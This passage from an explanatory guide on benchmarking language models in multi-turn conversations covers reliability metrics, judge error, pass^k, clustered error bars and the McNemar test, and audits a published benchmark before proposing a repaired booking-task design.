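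The five human raters also disagreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.33. All five gave the same rating in about a quarter of cases, and the yes-or-no judge matched them in 93% of those. It matched the most common rating 80% of the time when three or four raters agreed, and 76% when only two did. On the five-point scale, the match rates were 63%, 38% and 34%. A designer should therefore test each judging question on people first, and rewrite or drop any question they can't agree on.

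#### How a judge's mistakes change the measured loss

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. If 90% of a model's single-turn replies are good, the model scores 86.5%. If 60% of its replies in conversation are good, it scores 61%. The measured loss is therefore 25.5 points, although the true loss is 30. In general, the measured loss equals the true loss multiplied by the difference between the judge's two acceptance rates, here 0.85.

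This holds only if the judge is equally accurate on both versions. If it rejects more good replies in long conversations, the scores can show a drop in performance that didn't happen. To check for this, people can label a sample of replies from both versions as good or bad. The designer can then calculate how often the judge accepts good replies and how often it accepts bad ones, separately for each version. The sample should include plenty of both, because a judge that accepts everything looks accurate when nearly all the replies are good.

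### Average, aptitude and unreliability

A single run of each conversation can't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or fails different ones at random. From their ten runs of each task, Laban and Hayashi calculated three figures on a scale of 0 to 100:

- **Average score:** the mean of the ten scores.
- **Aptitude:** the 90th percentile, which estimates how well the model does when things go well.
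- **Unreliability:** the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile.

They calculate these for each task and then average over the tasks. In an example adapted from their paper, a model always solves nine of ten tasks in a single turn and always fails the tenth, so its average score is 90. In conversation, its average falls to 60, which can happen in several ways that can't be distinguished from the average alone.

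| Results in conversation | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine tasks solved six or seven times in ten, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Three tasks always solved, five solved six times in ten, two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(The paper gives the last figure as 60, but five tasks with a spread of 100 and five with no spread average 50.)

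In the first case, trying again would not help the user. In the second, a new conversation would often succeed.

The sharding study found something closer to the second case. Aptitude fell by an average of 16% from the single-turn version to the conversation, while unreliability rose by 112%. In conversation, good and bad runs of the same task differed by about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models mostly become less reliable rather than less able. Best-attempt scoring may contribute to this result because it raises the scores of good runs in conversation.

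Handa and Azad found the same pattern with retrieval, where aptitude fell by 1.9 points and unreliability rose from 13.4 to 19.7. Without retrieval, scores on good and bad runs fell by about the same amount, and unreliability stayed at about 16. Reliability can also change sharply when the average barely moves. Gemma 4 31B's average score fell by only 0.7 points with retrieval, but its unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0, because its good runs improved while its bad runs got worse.

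### Turning the temperature down to zero

Some of the variation between runs comes from a setting called temperature. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the program running the model picks a token. At a temperature of 1, the program picks at random according to those probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens. At 0 the program should always pick the likeliest one, though in practice replies can still vary a little.

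Laban and Hayashi tested whether a lower temperature would make conversations reliable. They varied the temperature of the tested model and of the simulated user, and measured unreliability.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 | GPT-4o at 1 | GPT-4o at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single turn, original wording | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| Single turn, joined shards | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
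| Conversation, user at 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
| Conversation, user at 0 | 38.5 | 30.5 | 35.8 | 29.7 |

In single-turn tests, setting the temperature to 0 removed most of the variation in GPT-4o's results. In multi-turn conversations, a spread of about 30 points remained even when both the model and the simulated user ran at a temperature of 0. The researchers think the spread remains because one different token in an early reply can change the user's next message, and the differences grow from there.

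When the simulated user's temperature is 1, results also vary with the user's wording and the order of the shards. To measure how consistently a model responds to identical messages, a designer can script the user's turns. The user's wording needs to vary if the benchmark should represent different people asking for the same thing. In either case, the tested model should run at the temperature its real users get, because results at temperature 0 may not reflect the model as people use it.

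### Why unreliability jumps on pass-or-fail tasks

Percentiles work well for scores with many possible values, but they are very coarse when a model either passes or fails a task and is run only ten times. Linear interpolation, a common way to calculate the 10th percentile, sorts the ten scores and takes the point nine-tenths of the way from the lowest to the second-lowest. With nine successes, those two scores are 0 and 100, so the 10th percentile is 90. With eight successes, both scores are 0, so the 10th percentile is also 0.

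| Successes in ten runs | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping from nine successes to eight raises unreliability from 10 to 100, and it stays at 100 for any count down to two. For pass-or-fail tasks, the benchmark's overall unreliability is therefore close to the share of tasks that the model both passed and failed at least twice. It doesn't show whether the model usually passes or fails those tasks.

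Chance also has a large effect on the unreliability score. A model with a steady 90% chance of solving a task will fail it at least twice in ten runs about 26% of the time. Such a model's expected unreliability is about 30 points, compared with 12 for a model with a 95% chance, so a small change in ability can look like a large change in reliability.

Unreliability also depends on the number of runs. With the same interpolation, a single failure gives an unreliability of 60 in five runs, compared with 10 in ten runs. Handa and Azad used five runs and answers that could earn partial credit, while Laban and Hayashi used ten runs and mostly pass-or-fail tasks, so their unreliability figures aren't directly comparable.

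### The chance that every run succeeds

Yao and colleagues define pass^k (read "pass hat k") as the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Pass@k suits problems where someone can check several answers and keep the best, but a customer whose booking goes wrong doesn't benefit from other runs that would have succeeded.

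If a model has an 80% chance of solving a task each time, its chance of solving it four times in a row is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The tester doesn't know the true chance, only that the model succeeded in *c* of *n* runs. Yao and colleagues therefore count how many of the possible groups of *k* runs contain only successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. With eight successes in ten runs and *k* = 4, 70 of the 210 possible groups of four runs contain only successes, so the estimate is 33%. Raising the observed 80% to the fourth power would give 41%, but that method overestimates on average. For ten, nine, eight and seven successes, the estimates are 100%, 60%, 33% and 17%, a much smoother decline than when reliability is measured by percentiles.

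The formula has to be applied to each task before averaging. A model that averages 80% on a benchmark has a pass^4 of 41% if it has an 80% chance of solving each task, but 80% if it always solves eight tenths of the tasks and never solves the rest. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o solved 61% in one run and just under 25% in all eight runs. If every task had been equally hard, the eight-run figure would have been about 2%, so the model must have been fairly reliable on some tasks. The agent ran at a temperature of 0 and the simulated user at 1.

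Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. The last column shows the share of tasks solved every time, divided by the average single-run score. *SEATauBench* (2026) uses this ratio to separate consistency from the average score.

| Model | Average of single runs | Solved in all 20 runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.71 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 0.21 |

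Claude Opus 5 led Kimi-K3 by 9 points in single runs and by 30 points in the share of tasks solved in every run. A benchmark with one run per task would have shown only the 9-point lead. The ratio should be reported with the average, because a model that always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never solves the others has a perfect ratio of 1.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never solves. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.4% of Li and colleagues' tasks at least once. It always solved about 11%, sometimes solved 78% and never solved 11%. These shares are easy to explain, but they depend on the number of runs. A task that a model solves 95% of the time has a 60% chance of counting as "always" solved after ten runs and a 36% chance after twenty.

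The average score, pass^k and these three shares together describe results on pass-or-fail tasks clearly. Aptitude and unreliability are more useful for graded tasks such as summaries, where pass^k would need an arbitrary pass mark.

### Error bars and grouped turns

A model that passes 80 of 100 independent dialogues has a score of 80%, but another 100 dialogues of the same kind would probably give a different result. The standard error, the usual measure of this uncertainty, is

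√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

If a model scores 80% on 100 dialogues, an approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, in each direction. The true score could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so a benchmark of this size can't reliably rank models that are three points apart. Halving the interval takes four times as many dialogues.

Scoring ten turns in each dialogue gives 1,000 scores, and the same formula would reduce the interval to 2.5 points. That is too optimistic because turns in one dialogue tend to succeed or fail together. A model that misunderstands the booking in turn 3 will probably still have it wrong in turn 4. If *m* is the number of turns per dialogue and *r* is the correlation between their scores, the standard error grows by a factor of

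√(1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

With ten turns and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9 and the interval is about 4.8 points. If every turn in a dialogue had the same result, the extra turns would add no information and the interval would return to 8 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for these calculations, notes that grouped standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones. It traces the method to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024).

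Repeated runs of one task also belong in one group, as do conversations made from the same source task. Running 100 tasks ten times measures performance on those tasks well but provides much weaker evidence about tasks outside the benchmark.

A method called the bootstrap handles all these cases without a formula. A program picks tasks at random, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set. It keeps every run and turn from each chosen task and recalculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. Handa and Azad resampled questions in this way. For their roughly 55,000 pairs of runs with complete retrieval, the loss was 11.6 points, with an interval from 9.9 to 13.4. If the pairs had been independent, the interval could not have extended more than 0.9 points either way, so ignoring the grouping by question would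 have made the result look at least twice as precise as it was.

Published error bars sometimes leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of conversations. On the MultiChallenge leaderboard of Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 58.97, with a 95% interval of ±0.42 points. A single run over 273 conversations would give about ±5.8. Repeated runs narrow the interval, but not nearly to ±0.42 when some conversations are much harder than others. The published interval probably describes how much the score varies across runs of the same conversations, rather than how much it would change on new ones.

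The leaderboard treats one model as better than another only if their intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious if the intervals are wide enough, but it can miss real differences. A paired test, which compares two models or conditions task by task, is more sensitive.

### Points, percentages and ceilings

Which model looks less robust can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. In Handa and Azad's tests without retrieval, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 42.6 to 34.8 and Qwen3 4B from 15.4 to 9.6. Luna lost more points (7.8 against 5.8), but Qwen lost a larger share of its score (38% against 18%). Publishing each model's scores before and after the drop lets readers calculate either measure.

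A drop in score is easier to interpret in points when a user wants to know how many more requests will fail. A model that scores 15 can't lose more than 15 points, and percentages account for this limit, but they can make one unlucky answer look like a large loss when the starting score is very low.

High scores cause a different problem, called a ceiling effect. When several models score about 99% on the single-turn version, their scores no longer show which is better at the tasks. In Tack and colleagues' study, GPT 5.4 nano matched larger models in its family on single-turn problems, but its score dropped far more in conversation. The small model may handle conversations worse, or it may have been so close to its limit on the problems that any added difficulty would have lowered its score. Testing the models on harder single-turn problems, or on the same problems with irrelevant text added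 in one message, would help distinguish these explanations.

Easy tasks can also hide a loss in conversation. If they make up most of a benchmark and models solve them in both single-turn and conversational form, the average score barely moves even when models do much worse on the harder tasks. Reporting results by difficulty solves this, as long as the designer sorts the tasks using one set of single-turn runs and measures the loss against a fresh set. If the designer uses the same runs for both, the tasks labelled easy will include some that the model solved by luck, and the average score on the easy tasks would fall in the next set of runs even without a conversation.

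## A published benchmark examined step by step

*Quantifying Conversational Reliability of Large Language Models under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Myung, 2026) tested nine models on three tasks involving a standing instruction, changes of topic, distractors and revisions. The paper appeared in March 2026, and an AAAI 2026 workshop lists it as an accepted poster. It is short enough to audit in full and includes the prompts that generated its dialogues.

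| Task | Single-turn version | Multi-turn version | Single-turn score | Multi-turn score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sentence limit | One message sets the limit and asks a question that invites a long answer | The user sets the limit first, and the last of several messages invites a long answer | 76.4% | 39.6% |
| Tool choice | One request needs one of six tools, such as weather or stock prices | The messages mix two to six of these subjects, and the model picks the tool for the last one | 99.9% | 76.3% |
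| Restaurant booking | One message gives the date, time and number of people | The user spreads the details out and may change them, chat or mention other people's bookings | 98.1% | 92.4% |

GPT-5 wrote about 100 dialogues for each version of each task. Each of the nine models answered every dialogue once, at a temperature of 0, which makes about 900 results per version. The scores above pool the results from all the models.

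Several of the study's choices are worth copying. All three tasks have pass-or-fail answers, so scoring needs no model judge. The single-turn versions show that some failures have little to do with conversation. For example, Ministral-8B kept to five sentences in only 27% of single messages, so its 11% rate in conversation is mostly due to trouble with the instruction itself. The study also published its prompts, so outsiders can check how the test works. Most of the problems below are visible only because of those prompts.

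### What the prompts generate

The paper describes each item as having a single-turn and a multi-turn variant, but separate prompts generate the two, and neither prompt includes the other variant's details. One might produce a booking for four on March 15 and the other a booking for two on Valentine's Day. The variants therefore form two sets of similar tasks, and their scores can differ because of content and wording as well as the number of turns. A matched single-turn version would keep the same booking, and a further control would account for rewording.

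The difference in wording matters most for the five-sentence limit. The single-turn prompt suggests asking for "a full story summary", while the multi-turn prompt suggests asking for "the whole story of Cinderella in detail". A summary fits into five sentences more easily than a whole story in detail, and a model could reasonably take "in detail" as permission to write more. Some of the 37-point drop may therefore come from a harder last question. Sending that question and the limit together in a single message would show how much.

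The paper also says that the conversation moves through unrelated topics after the user sets the limit. But the prompt specifies a conversation about one topic, so the task doesn't test topic changes unless the topic field contained a list. The prompt also requires GPT-5 to keep every scripted assistant reply within five sentences. Those replies remind the tested model of the rule, which should make the task easier.

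For tool choice and bookings, the multi-turn prompts call for only user messages. The paper doesn't specify whether the tested models replied after each message or received all the messages together. If the messages came together, the models had no chance to build on an early guess.

Unanswered messages also make the tool task ambiguous. In the paper's example, the user asks for Apple's stock price and then for the weather in Paris, and the correct answer is the weather tool. If nobody has answered the first question, a model might reasonably name both tools. Whether that counts as an error depends on the model's instructions, which the paper doesn't print.

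### Checking the text against the tables

These are the main results for each model, with the single-turn percentage first and the multi-turn percentage second.

| Model | Five-sentence limit | Tool choice | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 → 63 | 100 → 99 | 100 → 86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93 → 24 | 100 → 93 | 96 → 84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 → 89 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92 → 33 | 100 → 98 | 92 → 79 |
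| Qwen3-4B | 84 → 32 | 100 → 58 | 97 → 83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 → 27 | 100 → 89 | 98 → 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | 92 → 54 | 100 → 47 | 100 → 89 |
| Ministral-8B | 27 → 11 | 99 → 37 | 100 → 88 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58 → 20 | 100 → 71 | 100 → 89 |

Myung concludes that larger models lose less in conversation and names Qwen-32B as an example, but the evidence is mixed. The conclusion holds for the five-sentence limit, but on tool choice Qwen3-32B lost 53 points and Qwen3-8B only 11. The table has no results for Gemma-3-27B, another of the paper's examples.

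The paper also argues that length alone doesn't explain failures to keep the five-sentence limit, because accuracy "even peaks at 96%" at ten turns. But the 96% comes from the table for tool choice. The table for the five-sentence limit has no row for ten turns, and its highest score is 40%.

| Turns | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the five-sentence limit | 40% | 28% | 38% | 15% | 29% | 25% |

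The rows for six and eight turns are also strange. According to the prompt, the user and the assistant alternate and the user writes both the first and the last message, so the total must be an odd number. The conversations with an even number of turns may be malformed, for example because they end with an assistant message. Without them, accuracy falls at every step, from 40% to 38%, then 29%, then 25%, which is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

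This is still weak evidence that length causes the failures. The overall score of about 39% is possible only if nearly all the conversations had five or seven turns, so the scores for longer conversations probably come from very few dialogues. Tool-choice accuracy was 76% at six turns and 75% at fifteen, with no clear trend in between. It fell more clearly as more subjects were mixed together, from 98% with two to 64% with five, though it rose to 71% with six.

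A more serious problem is that the pooled booking score in conversation, 92.4%, is higher than the score of any of the nine models, so it cannot be their average. Their scores range from 79% to 89% and average 86.1%. The single-turn score is 98.1% in both tables, so the drop from single-turn to conversation is either 5.7 or 12 points, depending on which table is right.

### A booking with the friend's time

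One of the paper's sample errors is a short booking dialogue. The user asks for a table for three on April 18 at 7 pm, mentions that their friend Sarah booked for 6 pm, and then changes the number of people to four. The correct answer is April 18, 7 pm, four people. The paper lists this answer as the model's output but gives the time as 6 pm in the "Ground Truth" column.

Either the two columns are swapped or the stored answer is wrong. The text describes a model that overwrote the time after a distracting mention, which suggests a swap. If the stored answer is wrong, the scoring program penalised a correct response. GPT-5 wrote the stored answers along with the dialogues, and people checked only a sample, so some wrong answers could have remained.

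The scores are another reason to check the stored answers. Five different models, from Ministral-8B to Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 88% or 89% on the multi-turn bookings. If about 11 of the 100 stored answers were wrong or ambiguous, good models would all stop at about that level. The answer format could cause some of these errors because it allows only whole hours, so a booking moved to 7:30 has no valid answer. To settle the question fairly quickly, someone could list the dialogues that all nine models failed and solve them without seeing the stored answers.

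### What the McNemar test measures

Myung used the McNemar test to check whether the drops could be due to chance. The test applies to pairs of right-or-wrong results, here one model's results on the single-turn and multi-turn versions. Pairs with two right or two wrong answers don't show which version is harder, so the test ignores them. It counts the pairs in which the model was right only in the single-turn version (*b*) and those in which it was right only in the multi-turn version (*c*). If the two versions were equally hard, *b* and *c* should be about the same.

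The version of the test with a small correction for whole-number counts is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The larger the result, the less likely chance alone would produce such an imbalance. It would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

The paper publishes χ² but not *b* and *c*, which can be calculated from χ² and the scores. For the booking, 98.1% and 92.4% of 900 are 883 and 832 correct answers, so *b* − *c* is 51. The published χ² of 31.65 equals (51 − 1)² divided by *b* + *c*, so *b* + *c* is 79. Therefore *b* is 65 and *c* is 14.

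| Task | Right both times | Lost in conversation (*b*) | Gained in conversation (*c*) | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-sentence limit | 298 | 390 | 58 | 154 |
| Tool choice | 687 | 212 | 0 | 1 |
| Booking | 818 | 65 | 14 | 3 |

The counts are more informative than the test result. No tool-choice results improved in conversation, because the models failed only one single-turn item and so had almost no room to improve. With the five-sentence limit, 58 results improved in conversation. Some of these gains may reflect easier questions in the multi-turn set, since the two sets don't use the same questions.

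Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against both versions of the test that the benchmark paper reports, the corrected one above and an exact one. In 9,595 scenarios with no real difference, the exact test reported a difference only 2% of the time on average, against a limit of 5%, and a test this strict misses real differences. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts half the probability of the observed split from the one-sided probability and then doubles the result. In one of their medical examples, with 16 changes in one direction and 6 in the other, the exact test gives a probability of 0.053 and the mid-*p* test 0.035. Every version gives a very small probability for the large imbalances in this study, but the choice could matter in a benchmark with 100 items and one model.

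### Nine models and one flawed dialogue

All versions of the test assume the pairs are independent, but the 900 pairs come from about 100 items, each answered by nine models. If the stored answer for one dialogue is wrong, all nine models can be marked wrong on it, and the test counts that one mistake as nine separate pieces of evidence.

If four of the 100 booking dialogues were flawed and all nine models failed them, while every other result stayed the same, there would be 36 losses and no gains, and χ² would be 35² / 36, or about 34. This is higher than the paper's 31.65, so four flawed dialogues could produce a χ² that large even if conversation had no real effect.

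An adjusted test avoids this by treating each dialogue as one unit. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes one for a similar problem, in which patients and their relatives each answered several questions. For each dialogue *k*, the tester subtracts the number of models that gained from the number that lost and divides by the number of models:

*d*ₖ = (*b*ₖ − *c*ₖ) / *n*ₖ

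χ² = (Σ *d*ₖ)² / Σ *d*ₖ²

In the example, *d* is 1 for the four flawed dialogues and 0 for the rest, so χ² is 4² / 4, or 4. This value is barely above 3.84 and represents the evidence from four flawed dialogues much more fairly.

This calculation needs the results for each dialogue. The totals alone allow only an estimate of how much the error bars would widen. If the 900 pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the booking loss of 5.7 points would run from 3.8 to 7.6. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), a study of cultural values that first treated 837 responses as independent, found a correlation of 0.27 between responses to the same prompt. With that correlation among the nine models, the interval would run from 2.3 to 9.0. If all nine models always gained and lost together, it would run from about 0 to 11.

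The larger losses would stay above zero even under this extreme assumption, with intervals of about 25 to 49 points for the five-sentence limit and 15 to 32 for tool choice. The difference in scores between the two sets of dialogues is real, but the statistics can't show whether the conversation, the harder last questions or the missing replies caused it.

Adding more models would not solve the problem either, because a tenth model would add 100 results to each task but no new dialogues. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends comparing conditions item by item, so that the conclusion depends on the sample of independent items rather than on the few models tested.

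### A repaired design

The repair starts with 60 booking tasks, covering restaurants, trains, hotels and appointments. Each task has one correct answer that a verifier can check and a standing instruction to use the 24-hour clock. Each task becomes eight conversations, one for each combination of topic mixing, distractors and revisions switched on or off.

| Feature | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Topic mixing | The user asks neutral questions about the booking | The user starts another task, then returns to the booking |
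| Distractors | The user makes neutral remarks | The user mentions the sister's table on Saturday |
| Revisions | The user asks about the time but leaves it alone | The user moves the booking from 19:00 to 20:30 |

The "on" and "off" messages appear in the same positions and are about equally long, to control for length. The user's messages are scripted, and the tested model writes every reply. Every version ends with a request for the complete booking in one line.

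Each model runs every version five times, for a total of 60 × 8 × 5 = 2,400 conversations. It also runs the original and revised forms of each task five times in a single turn, which adds 600 runs. Liu and colleagues also used five runs per item. All runs use the model's normal temperature. At the sharding study's price of about 2.5 cents per conversation, the 2,400 conversations would cost $60 per model, though longer conversations and stronger models would cost more.

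*Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) used a similar arrangement to test 14 models, varying three features with two settings each. One feature was whether five identically worded questions were asked in one conversation or separately, so the conversation was the only difference. The single-turn version in the booking design likewise takes its wording from the conversation and puts all the requirements in one message.

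The order of work also matters. *Hy-MultiTurn* fixes the correct answer and the scoring criteria before anyone adds distractors, then checks that the added turns neither change nor reveal the answer. In one task about livestreaming, the answer depends on the user being in seventh grade, so the designers reject any added turn that implies the user is an adult. For the bookings, someone who hasn't seen the answers should solve all eight versions, and the original and revised answers must differ.

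#### Which comparison answers which question

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does spreading the task over turns lower the score? | The original single-turn version against the conversation with all three features off |
| Does topic mixing lower it further? | The four versions with topic mixing against the four without |
| Do distractors lower it further? | The four versions with distractors against the four without |
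| Does a revision lower it further? | The loss from the revised single-turn version to the four conversations with a revision, minus the loss from the original single-turn version to the four without |
| Do distractors make revisions harder? | The effect of a revision with distractors, minus its effect without them |
| Does the model succeed every time? | The share of tasks solved in all five runs, for each version |

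A revision changes the correct answer, and the revised task may be harder even in a single turn, so measuring the revision's effect requires single-turn scores on both the original and revised tasks. Suppose a model scores 96% on the original single-turn tasks and 92% on the revised ones. In conversation, it averages 84% without a revision and 70% with one. The conversational scores differ by 14 points, but 4 of those points also appear in the single-turn scores, so the revision itself accounts for the other 10.

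Using all eight versions is more efficient than running a separate experiment for each feature, because every conversation contributes to all three main comparisons. Each comparison is between two groups of 1,200 conversations. Testing every combination also shows whether features do more harm together than their separate effects would predict. In Myung's booking task, each dialogue combined complications at random, so the accuracies of 85% with a change of mind and 86% with chit-chat don't isolate the effect of either one.

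#### What 60 tasks can detect

To analyse the results, the designer averages the five runs of each version, calculates each comparison within a task, and then averages over the 60 tasks. The designer calculates the error bars using the task as the unit. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors based on groups, so 60 tasks are only just enough.

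*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for the smallest difference that a test has an 80% chance of detecting:

δ = 2.8 × √((ω² + σ₁²/*K* + σ₂²/*K*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of tasks and *K* the number of runs. ω² measures how much the true difference varies between tasks, and σ₁² and σ₂² measure how much repeated runs vary in the two conditions. With the example values in that paper (1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for each σ²), a benchmark with 60 tasks and five runs can detect a difference of about 15 points between two versions. The main comparisons are somewhat more sensitive because each side averages four versions. Two versions of one task may also be more alike than the two models in the paper's example, which would further increase sensitivity.

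The same 300 conversations per version could instead cover 300 tasks once each. That would lower the detectable difference to about 11 points, but the benchmark would no longer measure consistency. A designer who cares only about the average score is better off with more tasks than with more runs. Detecting a 5-point difference with five runs per task would take about 560 tasks, so the 60-task design is suited to finding large weaknesses.

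The error bars also depend on what the designer wants to claim. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set. Most readers will want to know about bookings in general, so the error bars have to include the uncertainty from testing only these 60.

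Comparing many models also raises the risk of finding a false difference. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models. Testing all six pairs without a correction produced at least one false difference 19% of the time. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of pairs reduced this to 4%. A ranking of nine models involves 36 pairs, so it needs this kind of correction even more.

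### Using a validity checklist

Bean and colleagues turned their review into eight recommendations, each with a short checklist. Applying them to both designs also reveals problems that better statistics can't fix.

| Recommendation | Myung's study | Repaired design |
|---|---|---|
| Define the ability | Reports three behaviours separately, but measures reliability with one run | Reports average success and consistency separately |
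| Measure only that ability | Has single-turn versions, but with different content | Uses the same task in every version |
| Choose representative tasks | GPT-5 wrote all the dialogues | Covers several kinds of booking and limits its claims to bookings |
| Explain reused data | Uses new dialogues | Uses new tasks |
| Prepare for contamination | Plans to release the data and describes no private set | Keeps an extra set of tasks private |
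| Use suitable statistics | Tests the differences, but treats 900 pairs as independent | Groups all results by source task |
| Analyse the errors | Gives breakdowns and examples, one with a doubtful label | Has people read the tasks that every model fails |
| Justify the claim | Explains why the tasks matter to businesses, without comparing them with real conversations | Compares the scripts with records of real bookings |

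Contamination means that a model has seen the test material in training. Private tasks help detect it because a model that has learned the public tasks should do noticeably better on them than on the private ones. For booking tasks, a designer can also change the names, dates and prices at each release, as long as the verifier still distinguishes the original answer from the revised one.

The checklist leaves room for judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers for Bean and colleagues, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In their worked example, Bean and colleagues call the well-known benchmark GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but note that it has no error analysis and recommend adding private questions. They suggest publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for every item the designer skipped. For the repaired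 design, the comparison with real bookings is the hardest item to complete, because companies rarely publish their customers' conversations.
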